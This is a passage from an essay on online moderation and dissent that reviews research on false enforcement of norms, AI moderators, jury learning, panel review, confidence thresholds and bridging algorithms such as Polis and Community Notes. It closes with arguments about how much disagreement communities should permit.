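Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, tested whether people behave this way. They define false enforcement as publicly enforcing a norm that one doesn't privately support. In one experiment, students rated three samples of non-alcoholic wine from the same bottle, one of them tainted with vinegar. Before giving their ratings, they saw those of four supposed fellow tasters, who rated one untainted sample far below the other and mostly below the tainted one. Of 51 students, 27 went along at least partly, rating the untainted sample that the group had marked down below the other untainted one. A fifth simulated taster then disagreed with the group and rated the two untainted samples equally.

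The students then graded one another's skill as tasters. Those who had conformed gave the dissenter lower grades than they gave the rest of the group when they expected the others to see the grades, but they preferred the dissenter when they graded in private.

In a second experiment, 76 students graded a deliberately meaningless academic text attributed to an invented Harvard professor. On a scale where an A counts as 4, their average grade was 1.56 in private and 2.73 after seeing others praise the text. Conformists again graded the dissenter lower than the others in public, but about the same in private.

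The difference between public and private grades is good evidence that students wanted to impress the group, because the researchers randomly assigned them to the two conditions. The samples were small, however, and students gave up nothing by criticising the dissenter. Students also seemed to need some doubt about the right answer before they would conform. In a pilot study where the group praised the vinegar wine, they didn't go along. Members of a subreddit may hold firmer opinions about helmets than students do about wine, but they may also care more about the group's approval than strangers in a laboratory do.

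False enforcement is useful only if it convinces other people that the enforcer is sincere. Willer and colleagues told 45 more students about someone who had publicly praised the meaningless text. The students thought this person privately had a higher opinion of the text if the person had also given a low grade to one of its critics (7.73 against 6.31 on a 10-point scale).

*Faking It Is Hard to Do* (Kim and Zuckerman Sivan, 2017) found an exception. In the study, 509 Americans read a story about students who had all publicly opposed a campus alcohol ban, except for one whose support for it came out by accident. They also learned that another student secretly supported the ban. If an administrator had asked the students to judge one another, readers were less suspicious of a student who criticised the exposed supporter than of one who declined to. But they were more suspicious of a student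 who criticised the supporter unprompted, and rated the likelihood that this student secretly supported the ban at 6.02 out of 10, compared with 3.83 for students who had said nothing.

This undermines the weakest premise of the emperor's dilemma, that attacking dissenters makes a person look sincere. Moderators may gain credibility by enforcing the rules because they have been asked to, but a member who joins a thread to denounce someone may only arouse suspicion. People might still denounce others if they misjudge how it looks, but the experiment did not test what enforcers expect.

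Despite this objection, false enforcement may help explain why some groups demand purity from their own members. If nearly everyone in the cycling subreddit says they support compulsory helmets, saying so does little to show loyalty. A supporter with private doubts can seem more loyal by attacking another supporter who admits that some of the evidence is weak. Other doubters then have more to fear and more reason to join in, so the group may punish smaller and smaller concessions even though few members want it to.

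Sincere conviction could produce the same behaviour. The bias that Ashokkumar and colleagues found among committed supporters of a cause appeared even though no fellow supporters were watching. Many demands for purity probably come from people who mean them. A group would have to compare what its members do in public with what they do in private to know how many of these demands are for show.

### What an AI moderator would change

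An AI moderator could take away much of the opportunity for false enforcement. If it removes a dissenting comment before anyone reads it, members can't attack it to look loyal. They might instead attack milder comments that the system leaves up, but nobody seems to have tested this.

It is less clear whether the norm would look more popular. Agents in Centola's simulation give in when others enforce the norm, not when others merely comply. Hiding dissent would therefore put no extra pressure on opponents and give true believers less reason to enforce it. But real people also judge what is normal by what they see, and a thread without objections suggests that nobody objects.

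A visible removal is an act of enforcement, so its effect depends on whose judgement members think it represents. If they see it as the decision of one program, it adds almost no pressure. If they instead react as if 30 percent of members had objected, then under the simulation's rules about 79 percent of opponents would comply and 46 percent would also enforce the norm. Pressure from these new enforcers would lead the rest to comply. This could happen even where all members can see one another, and the norm would survive if moderators later switched the system off.

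That outcome is less likely if, as Zhou and colleagues suggest, people regard bots as impersonal, though this may not hold for judgements about disrespect. Telling people that software made the decision, and under which written rule, should reduce the risk.

The removal record also doesn't show whether moderators believed in the norms they enforced. An AI moderator trained on false enforcement will learn the norm as if the moderators had believed in it, and retraining on its own decisions can preserve the norm. People stop enforcing an unpopular norm when they no longer need to prove themselves, but the software would keep enforcing it until somebody changed the software.

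### Data that could separate the models

All these models can produce a forum with fewer dissenting comments, so counting comments won't identify the mechanism. The models differ in what happens to the people who used to dissent.

| Model | What opponents of helmets do | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Bao and Liu | Keep reading but post less | Their civil posts get more views after moderation, and more dislikes than likes per view |
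| Dwork and colleagues | Stop visiting | After a ban, the first to leave are those who liked reading the banned members' posts |
| Centola and colleagues | Keep posting but express the majority's view | Their anonymous answers contradict their public comments, and attacks on dissenters become rarer when nobody can see who made them |

A subreddit could test Bao and Liu's mechanism without leaving any abuse up. Its moderators could pin randomly chosen civil posts from both sides to the top of the page for a day. If extra exposure discourages the minority, opponents whose posts were pinned should write less over the following weeks than opponents whose posts were not, while supporters whose posts were pinned should write more. To test for false enforcement, moderators could let members flag comments, show the flaggers' names in some threads, chosen at random, and compare how often members flag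 polite dissent in each group. Testing Dwork's model would require records of who still visits, which the site has but volunteer moderators generally don't.

Existing evidence doesn't strongly favour any of the three models. The self-silencing in Zhao and colleagues' survey fits both fear of hostile reactions and fear of enforcement. None of the models would predict the extra comments from outliers in Oswald and colleagues' private subreddits.

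## Moderation systems that take disagreement into account

When five people rate a comment and three call it toxic, developers usually label it toxic and train a model on that label, ignoring the other two ratings. Removal records also don't show when moderators disagreed. Some designs keep these disagreements and use them to choose whose judgement the software copies, or to decide which removals need a second look. These designs are part of pluralistic alignment, the effort to build AI systems that can serve people with conflicting values.

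### Jury learning

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets whoever runs a classifier choose the people whose judgements it imitates. The study used 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The 17,280 raters had also given their gender, race, politics and other details. If any rating of 1 or more counts as "toxic", two people who rated the same comment disagreed 35.9 percent of the time.

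The method has four steps:

1. Train a model to predict how each person in the collection would rate a new comment, using the text, that person's other ratings and the groups they belong to.
2. Describe the twelve seats on a jury, for example six conservatives and six liberals.
3. Draw people who fit the seats, predict their ratings and average them.
4. Repeat this with 100 juries and take the median of their averages. A median of 1 or more means "toxic".

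Drawing many juries keeps one unusual juror, or one bad prediction, from deciding the case.

The model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier that predicts the same rating for everyone. A version given people's groups but not their individual histories was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from the individual histories. Knowing only that a juror is conservative therefore helps fairly little in predicting how they will judge a particular comment.

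The researchers asked 18 volunteer moderators, nearly all from the chat platform Discord, to each compose a jury for a hypothetical social network. The 16 usable juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members found in the original data. On average, they changed 13.6 percent of the ordinary classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that the original raters had disagreed about more than usual.

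Some of those decisions would probably have changed with any jury. Even when the jurors were the people who had rated a comment, the jury model predicted their average rating more accurately than the ordinary classifier did, with an error of 0.27 compared with 0.41. Comparing the moderators' juries with randomly drawn ones, using the same model for both, would show how much the choice of jurors mattered. The 13.6 percent includes changes in both directions. Six of the 16 moderators expected their juries to rate more comments as toxic, which might protect the targets of abuse but could also lead to the removal of some polite dissenters' comments.

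The main objection is that somebody has to choose the jury. Suppose supporters of compulsory helmets on the cycling subreddit would rate a polite objection 1.2 on average, and opponents would rate it 0.2. A jury of nine supporters and three opponents averages 0.95, so the comment stays up. With ten supporters and two opponents, the average is 1.03, and the software removes it. Gordon and colleagues' system can search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict, so members could at least find out that changing a single juror would have kept the comment up.

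Gordon and colleagues let whoever deploys the classifier choose the jury, and acknowledge that this person could exclude a group that matters. They recommend publishing the jury's composition so that people can challenge it. On a subreddit, the moderators would normally choose, and those who dislike an opinion may well pick jurors who dislike it too. Still, members can argue about a jury that gives one group ten seats and another two much more easily than about the hidden associations in a fine-tuned model.

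A subreddit would also need its own raters, because strangers' ratings of toxicity are a poor guide to how cyclists judge an argument over helmets. Members would have to rate comments and disclose their views, and those with the least popular views have the most reason to refuse. The researchers also warn that private details about jurors could leak. Combining several models' votes doesn't solve this problem. The specialist models in MoMoE, by Goyal and colleagues, represent different communities or kinds of violation rather than disagreeing members of one community.

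### Panels for contested cases

Jury learning simulates its jurors, but similar predictions can also show when real moderators should vote. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) predicts how each member of a moderation team would judge a reported comment. It learns from the team's log, which must record who made each decision but needs only one decision per comment.

Suppose a moderator has made an initial decision *h*, which is 1 for removal and 0 for keeping the comment. If *M* is the share of the team that the model expects to favour removal, the best of the strategies they tested ranks cases for panel review by

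priority = |*h* − *M*|

A case goes to a panel when the moderator's decision differs sharply from the model's prediction for the team. In the researchers' simulations, a second person then voted, and a third broke any tie.

On the same toxicity ratings that Gordon's team used, sending just over 30 percent of cases to panels made decisions almost as consistent as sending all of them. In a more realistic test, 34 paid participants applied r/ChangeMyView's rule against rudeness, and the system had to send about 60 percent of cases to panels for the same benefit. That is a lot of extra work for volunteers.

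The model was poor at predicting which of those comments would divide people. It was right 62 percent of the time, about as often as the participants. But the published precision and recall imply that roughly 39 percent of the comments were contested, so a program that always predicted agreement would have been right about 61 percent of the time.

A larger problem for dissent is that "consistent" here means matching the majority of raters. Suppose four of the cycling subreddit's five moderators would remove polite objections to helmets and the fifth would keep them. If they share the work equally, one objection in five stays up. With accurate predictions, the objections that the fifth moderator keeps get a priority of 0.8, and those that the others remove get 0.2. The system therefore sends the objections that were kept to panels, where the other moderators outvote the fifth. If only one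 of the five would remove such objections, the same procedure would restore the ones that moderator removed.

Ranking cases by the chance that two moderators would disagree avoids this asymmetry by giving kept and removed objections the same priority, so the fifth moderator would also see some of the removals. In the toxicity simulations, this ranking did not seem to improve consistency, because a panel on an evenly split question is almost as likely to side with the minority as with the majority. A community that wants to discover its own intolerance might still prefer this ranking. The fifth moderator would still lose most votes, but the team would learn that it disagreed about what the rule meant.

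Koshy and colleagues also had six moderators try Venire on a practice queue of real comments from r/ChangeMyView. All of them started panels when they were unsure. One would also start a panel when they disagreed with a commenter, to keep personal bias out of the decision. A second opinion could help a dissenter in such cases. The test did not include a working subreddit. In earlier interviews, some moderators worried that panels would delay decisions. Delays would matter less if polite comments stayed up during the vote.

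Moderators can also use contested cases to rewrite a vague rule, as in *PolicyCraft*, a tool for writing policies by discussing concrete cases. *PolicyCraft* (2024) reports that, in trials with two classes, votes showed more agreement on policies written with the tool than on those written with a simpler system. Participants also found it easier to understand why others disagreed with them. The study measured agreement by entropy, which is 1 when votes split evenly and 0 when they are unanimous. Entropy would also fall if opponents gave up and voted with everyone else, so a community using the tool should let people vote anonymously.

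### Sending uncertain cases to people

A community without a log of who made each decision can let the software act when the model's confidence is high and send everything else to the review queue. Jev, the model that Mazzoni and Failla tested with precedents, was right in at most four fifths of its confident decisions on subreddit rules. The results on four other collections varied widely. The last column of the table shows how many mistakes would escape review if the software acted alone whenever its confidence was at least 80 percent.

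| Collection | Decisions with at least 80% confidence | Share of those that were right | Unreviewed mistakes per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateModerate (Facebook's hate-speech policy) | 35.5% | 75.8% | 86 |
| OLID (offensive tweets) | 54.6% | 85.5% | 79 |
| HateXplain (offensive posts) | 48.3% | 74.9% | 121 |
| ModerationBench (posts on Bluesky) | 71.9% | 94.3% | 41 |

If the confidence values were calibrated, at least 80 percent of these decisions would be right in every row. Jev fell short on two of the four collections. Its confidence was still useful on Bluesky posts, where its less confident decisions were right only about 67 percent of the time. Laya, the other model in the study, did worse. Its confident decisions on Bluesky posts were right 63.4 percent of the time, slightly less often than its decisions overall. A threshold that works for one model or community may be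 useless for another, so moderators need to check it on their own comments.

Even with a perfectly calibrated model, confidence-based review would miss a community's consistent intolerance. If moderators removed 95 of every 100 polite objections to helmets, the model would give the next one a 95 percent probability of removal, and nobody would review it. Confidence-based review helps most where past decisions were mixed. To catch consistent intolerance, moderators would still have to reread a random sample of the high-confidence removals.

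### Requiring support from more than one group

Bridging methods favour proposals that win support from people who otherwise disagree. The online consultation platform Polis is one of the best-known examples. Participants agree with, disagree with or pass on short statements, and software groups the participants by their votes. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the formula that ranks the statements by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees.

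A subreddit could rank proposed removals in the same way. For example, it might have 90 members who support compulsory helmets and 10 who oppose them. Removal A would take down a comment that calls helmet laws useless, and removal B would take down one that mocks an injured rider.

| | Supporters in favour | Opponents in favour | Plain vote | Product of group shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal A | 72 of 90 (80%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 73% | 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08 |
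| Removal B | 63 of 90 (70%) | 7 of 10 (70%) | 70% | 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 |

A plain vote ranks A above B, but the product ranks B far above A. Polis actually adds 1 to each group's agreeing votes and 2 to its total, so a group with no votes counts as one half. This changes the scores to 0.13 for A and 0.46 for B but doesn't change their order.

Members vote here on removals rather than on the comments themselves, so an unpopular comment stays up unless there is broad support for removing it. Requiring broad support before publication would have the opposite effect. If all the opponents and 10 percent of the supporters liked the comment about helmet laws, its bridging score would be 0.10, while a remark about better street lighting that 80 percent of each group liked would score 0.64. A subreddit that displayed only high-scoring comments would hide nearly all dissent on the questions that divide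 it most.

The formula also gives small groups something close to a veto. The Computational Democracy Project intends this, so that one united group can stop a statement from scoring highly even if every other group supports it. But if the ten members enjoy posting abuse and all object to removing an abusive comment, the product is 0 even when the other 90 all want it removed. A removal that only 30 percent of each group supports scores 0.09 and ranks higher. A sensible compromise would be to enforce rules against threats and insults without a vote, and to require support from both sides only for removals under vague rules such as "low quality".

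Members can also cheat by pretending to belong to the minority. Suppose six helmet supporters in a community of 100 vote like opponents on everything except removals A and B, so that the software groups them with the opponents. They then vote for A and against B. Seven of the 16 apparent opponents now support A. If the six would otherwise have backed both removals, A's score rises to 0.34 and B's falls to 0.30, which reverses the ranking.

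One person may be able to do this alone. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, notes that Polis usually recognises participants by a browser cookie, so somebody who clears it may count as several people. Requiring a login would help, but Reddit users can open more than one account.

### Finding the groups

Even when everyone votes honestly, the result depends on where the software draws the boundaries between groups. Gelauff examined 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 voters each. Polis looks for between two and five groups, so it will divide even a community that has no real factions. It also updates the groups as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous grouping. When Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone, the result matched the number Polis had reported in only 70 of 112 conversations. Neither number is necessarily right, but a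 minority's power to block a removal shouldn't depend on the order in which people voted.

Polis also influences which opinions people vote on. Under the rule that applied from 2018 to March 2025, and again from July 2026, statements that attract agreement are more likely to be shown. After ten votes, a statement that everyone agreed with has 121 times the priority of one that everyone disagreed with, other things being equal. The formula also favours statements that separate the groups, which partly offsets this, but an opinion that early voters dislike may rarely be shown to people who would support it.

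The organisers of a conversation can also reject statements. In conversations where participants voted on only a small part of a large pool, organisers rejected about 45 percent of the statements participants submitted. Gelauff found that, among statements with at least ten votes, the rejected ones drew 9.3 percentage points less agreement than comparable statements, mainly because more people passed on them; disagreement was not significantly higher. Organisers therefore seem to have removed unclear or irrelevant statements more than unpopular ones, although the comparison excludes statements they rejected before anyone could vote.

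Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, object to relying on any single division into groups. They also show that multiplying group shares can favour a lopsided result. Suppose a community has 70 helmet supporters and 30 opponents, and two proposals have 60 backers each. If 60 percent of each group backs the first proposal, it scores 0.36. If 30 supporters and all 30 opponents back the second, it scores about 0.43 and wins, although most supporters reject it. The score rises with the number of pairs that can be formed from one backer in each group, which is 42 × 18 = 756 for the first proposal and 30 × 30 = 900 for the second. Remesh, a similar platform, uses the lowest group share instead and would rank the first proposal higher.

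Their alternative treats every statement as a division between those who approve of it and those who don't. To score a proposal, the software measures its support across each of these divisions and averages the results. In one version, called pairwise disagreement, a proposal scores well if many pairs of its backers disagree about other things. On data from French presidential elections and from Polis, the new measures were much less sensitive to missing votes than Polis's own method. This is an advantage because most people vote on only a fraction of the statements.

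However, the average gives every statement equal weight. If cyclists vote on 50 statements about tyres and one about helmets, the division over helmets will contribute about 2 percent of the score. Someone could therefore weaken the protection for helmet opponents by submitting more statements about tyres. The method used by Blair and colleagues still requires somebody to choose the statements, even though nobody has to choose the groups.

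In a small subreddit where people know one another's views, a simpler rule might work as well as any of these formulas. The moderators could require one helmet supporter and one opponent to approve the removal of any comment that contains no insult. This needs at least one moderator from the minority, and a stubborn one could block reasonable removals, but nobody has to infer anything from voting data.

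### The Community Notes model

Community Notes lets users of X, formerly Twitter, attach corrections and context to posts, and shows a note publicly only if people with differing viewpoints find it helpful. It began under the name Birdwatch. The model that Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe places people on a continuous scale instead of sorting them into groups. It predicts the rating that user *u* gives note *n*, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful, as

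predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

Here *μ* is the general tendency to call notes helpful, and *i*ᵤ is how generous this rater is. The model estimates the rater's position on the scale, *f*ᵤ, and the note's position, *f*ₙ, from the ratings. Their product is positive when both are on the same side. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint, and a note needed a value of at least 0.40 to appear.

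The software fits the model by minimising the squared prediction errors plus a penalty for large parameter values. The penalty on the *i* terms and *μ* is five times as heavy as that on the *f* terms, so the fit attributes ratings to shared viewpoint wherever possible. A note gets a high *i*ₙ only if people at different points on the scale rate it helpful.

As a simplified example, suppose *μ* + *i*ᵤ is 0.3 for everyone, and that 90 raters have a position of 0.5 and ten have a position of −0.5. A partisan note with *i*ₙ = 0.2 and *f*ₙ = 1 gets a predicted rating of 1 from the 90 and 0 from the ten, for an average of 0.9. A note with *i*ₙ = 0.5 and *f*ₙ = 0 gets 0.8 from everyone. The partisan note has the higher average, but only the second note has an *i*ₙ above the threshold of 0.40. A subreddit could apply the same model to votes on proposed removals.

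The 2022 version used a single scale because a second one added little accuracy. On Twitter, that scale was probably close to a left-right political scale. On the cycling subreddit, the strongest division might be between racers and commuters. If most people in both groups dislike criticism of compulsory helmets, removing that criticism will appear to have broad support, because the scale won't capture the objections of opponents of compulsory helmets in each group.

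The system also dropped roughly half of its raters. It fitted the model once to get provisional results, then removed people whose early ratings had agreed with those results less than 66 percent of the time, along with people whose own notes had done badly. This was meant to stop very low-quality users from influencing the scores, and a system open to manipulation needs some such defence. But a helmet opponent who regularly voted against popular removals would look much like a bad rater and could lose any say in the final result.

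In an April 2022 survey, people who saw notes that the model had scored highly were about 26 percent less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw the post alone. Nearly 80 percent of Democrats and close to half of Republicans found the notes helpful. An earlier survey had compared the model with simpler methods, including one that required 84 percent of raters to call a note helpful. The model's choices did about three percentage points better among Democrats and ten among Republicans. Bridging thus helped more among Republicans, who liked the notes less, though a large gap between the parties remained.

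### What tests on live communities would have to measure

Wojcik and colleagues also ran a randomised test on Twitter, in which people who saw a note on a post were 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or retweet the post. That reduction is good if the post is misleading, but harmful if the note contradicts a legitimate opinion. The result doesn't show whether people with unpopular opinions became more willing to express them.

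The evaluations of the other systems didn't measure this either. Gordon's moderators designed juries for an imaginary platform, Koshy's used a practice queue, and Mazzoni and Failla worked with stored posts. Governments and political movements have used Polis with real participants, but Gelauff's data come from conversations without a comparison group. Gelauff also mentions a randomised trial in which people felt better represented by a summary based on social-choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, than by Polis's, but feeling represented by a summary doesn't show that someone is willing to disagree in a thread.

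Researchers could test these designs directly by randomly assigning a few dozen subreddits either to their usual moderation or to one of the designs. Assigning threads within a single subreddit would be easier, but a member whose objection stays up in one thread may become bolder in the others, which would hide the difference between the systems. Researchers could use Zhao's questionnaire before and after the change to measure members' willingness to dissent. They would also need to track how much abuse stays up, because insults can silence dissenters too.

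## How much disagreement a community must allow, and who decides

Even if such trials found a design that protects dissenters, people would still have to decide which communities ought to accept dissent. An AI moderator could enforce a restriction equally well whether or not people thought it was justified. Few would object if a forum for people giving up alcohol removed a polite post in praise of wine, but many would if a city's only forum removed polite criticism of the mayor.

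### Why a community might exclude opposing views

Freedom of association includes some freedom to exclude people. A forum for vegan cooks that had to host every argument for eating meat would have little room left for recipes, and the people it turned away could still make their case elsewhere. *The Federalists of the Internet*, a law-review article about Reddit, adds that local moderation promotes diversity and allows for ideological differences across a site.

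The philosopher Nancy Fraser gave a stronger reason in a 1990 essay on what she called subaltern counterpublics. She argued that when groups of unequal power debate in a single arena, the dominant group's assumptions shape what counts as a reasonable contribution, so subordinated groups need spaces of their own to work out what they think. Her main example was the American feminist movement, which used its own journals, bookshops and conferences to develop terms such as "sexual harassment". Women might never have finished developing that idea if they had had to justify it to a sceptic at every meeting. Moderators of a support forum like r/creepyPMs could defend removing courteous challenges on the same grounds.

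Fraser's argument doesn't cover every forum that dislikes disagreement. Supporters of compulsory helmets, for example, are not a subordinated group in a subreddit where they form the majority. Fraser also expected counterpublics to take their ideas to a wider public eventually, and acknowledged that some counterpublics are anti-democratic.

People who disagree with a subreddit can also leave it. In *Beyond the Front Page of the Internet*, Reddit's end-of-2025 message, chief executive Steve Huffman told users whose perspective isn't represented that they can create the community they want. This is realistic for some subjects. Huffman's list of popular subreddits includes three for interesting pictures and facts, each with more than five million weekly visitors.

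### Why the option to leave may not be enough

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long argued that insulated groups polarise. When people who lean the same way discuss a question, most of the new arguments they hear support their side, and those who want the group's approval have a reason to sound slightly more committed than the rest. In 2005 Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie brought together about 60 people from two Colorado cities, one liberal and one conservative, to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in small, like-minded groups. Afterwards, even in anonymous answers, the liberals were generally more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, and members of each group differed less from one another.

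Those groups met once, in person. Members of a subreddit read other things too, and nearly everyone in Zhao's survey was active in more than one community. Huffman goes further in his message, asserting that no strongly held worldview on Reddit exists unchallenged. That may be true of the site as a whole, but a challenge in one subreddit doesn't reach people who read only another.

Sunstein accepts that like-minded groups can develop ideas that a wider debate would have suppressed, so he and Fraser disagree less than they first appear to. Both would worry most about a group whose members never argue with anyone outside it.

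Leaving a community can also mean giving up a lot, because a city has only one subreddit with its plain name, and a new forum starts without the old one's readers or archive. In October 2026 the moderators of r/opensource, a subreddit for freely shared software, banned projects coded with AI, according to *Reddit Open Source Forum Bans AI And Demands Users Speak English* (Velasco, 2026). *Reddit's open-source AI ban is punishing the independent developers* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the new rules also set requirements for a project's age, number of contributors and existing audience. Although these rules restrict who may post rather than what they may think, a developer with a new one-person project lost access to an established audience and could not replace it by opening an empty subreddit.

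The economist Albert Hirschman described a further harm in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members of a declining organisation can leave (exit) or complain (voice), and those who care most about its quality are often the first to leave, so the organisation loses its most effective critics. Suppose the cycling subreddit has 60 supporters of compulsory helmets and 40 opponents. If 20 opponents move to another forum, opponents fall from 40 to 25 percent of the members and have less chance of changing a rule they dislike.

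Seth Frey and Nathan Schneider argue that online communities offer plenty of exit but little "effective voice", meaning a way for members to change a decision. Members usually have "affective voice" instead: they can express their feelings and hope that someone in charge responds. This can get results, as when a backlash on r/opensource won a promise to revisit the rules, but that outcome depended on the moderators' willingness to listen.

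### When a community's own norms are the problem

Reddit's incel communities show why an AI moderator can't be judged only by how faithfully it follows local norms. Incels belong to a deeply misogynistic subculture of men who blame women or society for their lack of romantic relationships. *Incels on Reddit* (Gillett and Suzor, 2021) examined archived discussions about moderation in three incel subreddits and in r/ForeverAlone, whose members talk about similar troubles but mostly don't identify as incels.

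As Reddit threatened to restrict or ban the three incel subreddits, their moderators and members became more defensive and worked harder to keep critics out. They denied that their posts did harm, condemned the people who complained, and described their communities as support groups for bullied and oppressed men. Some tried to comply with the letter of Reddit's rules while keeping the same norms. Reddit eventually banned all three subreddits.

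An AI moderator trained on those removals would probably have learned to remove the critics and leave the misogyny up, and it might have scored very well on agreement with past moderators. Any community can call itself a support group or a counterpublic, so its description of itself isn't enough to show whether it deserves the exemption.

Gillett and Suzor compared four communities and found that moderators of r/ForeverAlone removed harmful posts more actively and banned the people who wrote them, which made room for other members to question toxic claims. The study can't establish how much of the difference was due to moderation, because it covers only four communities and people who joined r/ForeverAlone may have been less hostile to begin with. It still undermines the idea that fewer removals always mean more disagreement.

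Banning a whole community also has drawbacks. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier research in which banning a group from a platform made it less active and less able to attract newcomers, but sometimes left a smaller and more radical community elsewhere.

Strict rules can also support disagreement, as they do on r/changemyview, which removes an unusually large share of posts but lets users argue for any conclusion.

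A community has a better claim to restrict opinion if it is open about the restrictions and the people it excludes have somewhere comparable to go. A recovery group usually meets both conditions, while a city's main forum seldom meets the second. Meeting both would not excuse the abuse in the incel subreddits, so a site also needs limits that apply to every community, whatever its members prefer.

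### Rules that say whether an opinion is off limits

The cycling subreddit could write, "You may argue for or against helmet laws, but don't insult anyone." Or it could write, "This forum is for people campaigning for helmet laws, and we remove arguments against them." The second rule is less tolerant, but an opponent can read it and go elsewhere before spending an hour on a post. Members should not have to put up with a forum that publishes the first rule but enforces the second.

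Direct evidence that such wording encourages dissent is lacking. In the r/science experiment, posting the rules brought in more newcomers, but the experiment didn't compare rules on opinion with rules on conduct. If an AI moderator works from written rules, a statement that both sides are welcome should at least make it more likely to allow a polite objection. Moderators can check this with the matched pairs of comments described earlier.

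Kiene, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities*, interviewed 40 leaders of subreddits, fan wikis and independent social-media servers. They found that leaders sometimes adopt rules to show other communities what theirs stands for, rather than to solve a problem inside it. A ban on an opinion may therefore begin as a way to distinguish a forum from its rival. If an AI moderator then enforces the ban on every comment, it limits what members can say in a way the leaders may never have wanted.

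Moderators also make exceptions to rules. Abonizio, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Intelligence Online*, studied 13 communities on five platforms. They describe a subreddit that banned self-promotion but allowed it on "Promo Friday". Software that enforced only the ban would remove those Friday promotions. A UFO discussion group in the same study had a separate channel for conflicts, with looser rules. A forum for one side of a question could similarly set aside a thread for objections. Its members would still see opposing arguments, but only if they opened the thread.

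### Reasons and appeals

A useful removal reason states which rule the comment broke, which part broke it, and whether software made the decision. A dissenter should also be able to tell whether the argument can stay if the wording changes, which is clear from "Please repost this without the last sentence" but not from "low quality".

There is fairly good evidence that giving reasons for removals helps. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues cite research in which people were more likely to post again after a removal if they thought it was fair, and other work suggesting that bystanders learn from public explanations. Shan and Qiu's results also suggest that reasons help. None of this establishes that members keep expressing the same opinion.

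An appeal is more useful if it goes to someone other than the person who made the first decision, but appeals within a team correct one person's bias much better than a bias the team shares. Suppose only one of the cycling subreddit's five moderators removes polite objections to helmets. Any other moderator who hears the appeal will restore the comment. If four of the five remove such objections, however, an appeal to a randomly chosen colleague succeeds only one time in four. Panel review has the same weakness.

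A human who reviews an AI moderator's decision is a different decider, but may not be an independent one, because the model may have learned from that reviewer's own removals. Hiding the model's decision until the reviewer has decided would at least prevent the reviewer from simply deferring to it.

Large platforms reversed almost 50 million of their own decisions affecting users' content or accounts in two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). That is a good argument for having appeals, but calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many decisions the platforms made and how many of those they didn't reverse were wrong.

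### Guidance before posting

Moderators can also prevent some removals by warning people while they write. Reddit's Post Guidance feature compares a draft with patterns moderators chose, then shows a message or blocks the post. On r/AskReddit, for example, it can block a post whose title doesn't end with a question mark.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, two of whom worked at Reddit, tested the feature in 33 subreddits that had opted in. They randomly chose which of the 97,616 people who began writing a post over 63 days would have the feature, and measured what each person did over the next 28 days.

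People with the feature submitted 13 percent fewer posts, but the number of their posts still up after 72 hours was 5.8 percent higher (*p* = 0.03). If 60 of every 100 posts survived without guidance, about 63 of 87 would survive with it. Automod removed 34.9 percent fewer posts, and members reported 9.4 percent fewer. The number that human moderators removed did not change significantly. Posts also attracted 28.6 percent more comments and 36.1 percent more upvotes. But the feature didn't make people more active in the subreddits generally, and the 1.4 percent fall in their number of active days was not statistically significant.

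The experiment is strong evidence that guidance helps people follow formatting rules, so they don't lose a post over a missing question mark. The benefit was similar for newcomers and veterans. The experiment is much weaker evidence about dissent, because it covered posts, not comments, where most arguments happen, and the results don't separate people who corrected a draft from people who dropped an opinion.

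Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest extending the feature with machine-learning models, which could handle rules such as "Be kind". Such a model could help someone remove an insult and keep the argument. It could also make suppression harder to detect, because if it warns an opponent of helmets that a polite draft looks disrespectful and the person gives up, there is no removal to appeal or audit. A subreddit that tries this should let people post despite the warning, at least when the rule is vague, and count how many drafts they abandon after each kind of warning.

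### Public statistics and oversight by the platform

Justin Huang, whose study found political bias in removals on local subreddits, told Godfrey in an interview that platforms should give moderators guidelines on proper and improper reasons for removal, teach them about the harm that biased removals cause, and notify users whose content is removed. He also recommended that platforms publish the volume of removals, so that public scrutiny can restrain abuse, and use analytics to flag moderators who may be politically biased.

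The proposals follow sensibly from Huang's findings, but the study didn't test any of them. A total number of removals would be misleading by itself, because r/changemyview would look worse than a forum that quietly removed a few well-argued objections. Statistics would be more informative if they showed removals under each rule, the share made by software, and the results of appeals. Someone would still have to check a sample of comments to find out which opinions had disappeared.

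Reddit's recent changes make outside scrutiny harder. Subreddits now display a weekly count of contributions that excludes removed posts and comments, according to The Verge's *Reddit is dropping subscriber counts on subreddits*. Heer (2026), in *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down*, quotes a Reddit employee announcing that the remaining public access to the site's data interface will end in March 2027. Researchers will need another way to measure removals independently. The Wikimedia Foundation also leaves volunteers' decisions out of its transparency report, but readers can find them on each article's talk page.

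A platform that monitored its moderators for bias would need to handle false alarms carefully. Suppose 500 of 10,000 subreddits have seriously biased moderators, and an automated test catches 80 percent of those but wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. It would flag 400 biased teams and 475 innocent ones. A flag could therefore justify reviewing some of the removed comments, but not penalizing the moderators.

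A platform would also have to decide what balance of opinion it expects, so Huang's proposal suits local subreddits better than forums devoted to one side.

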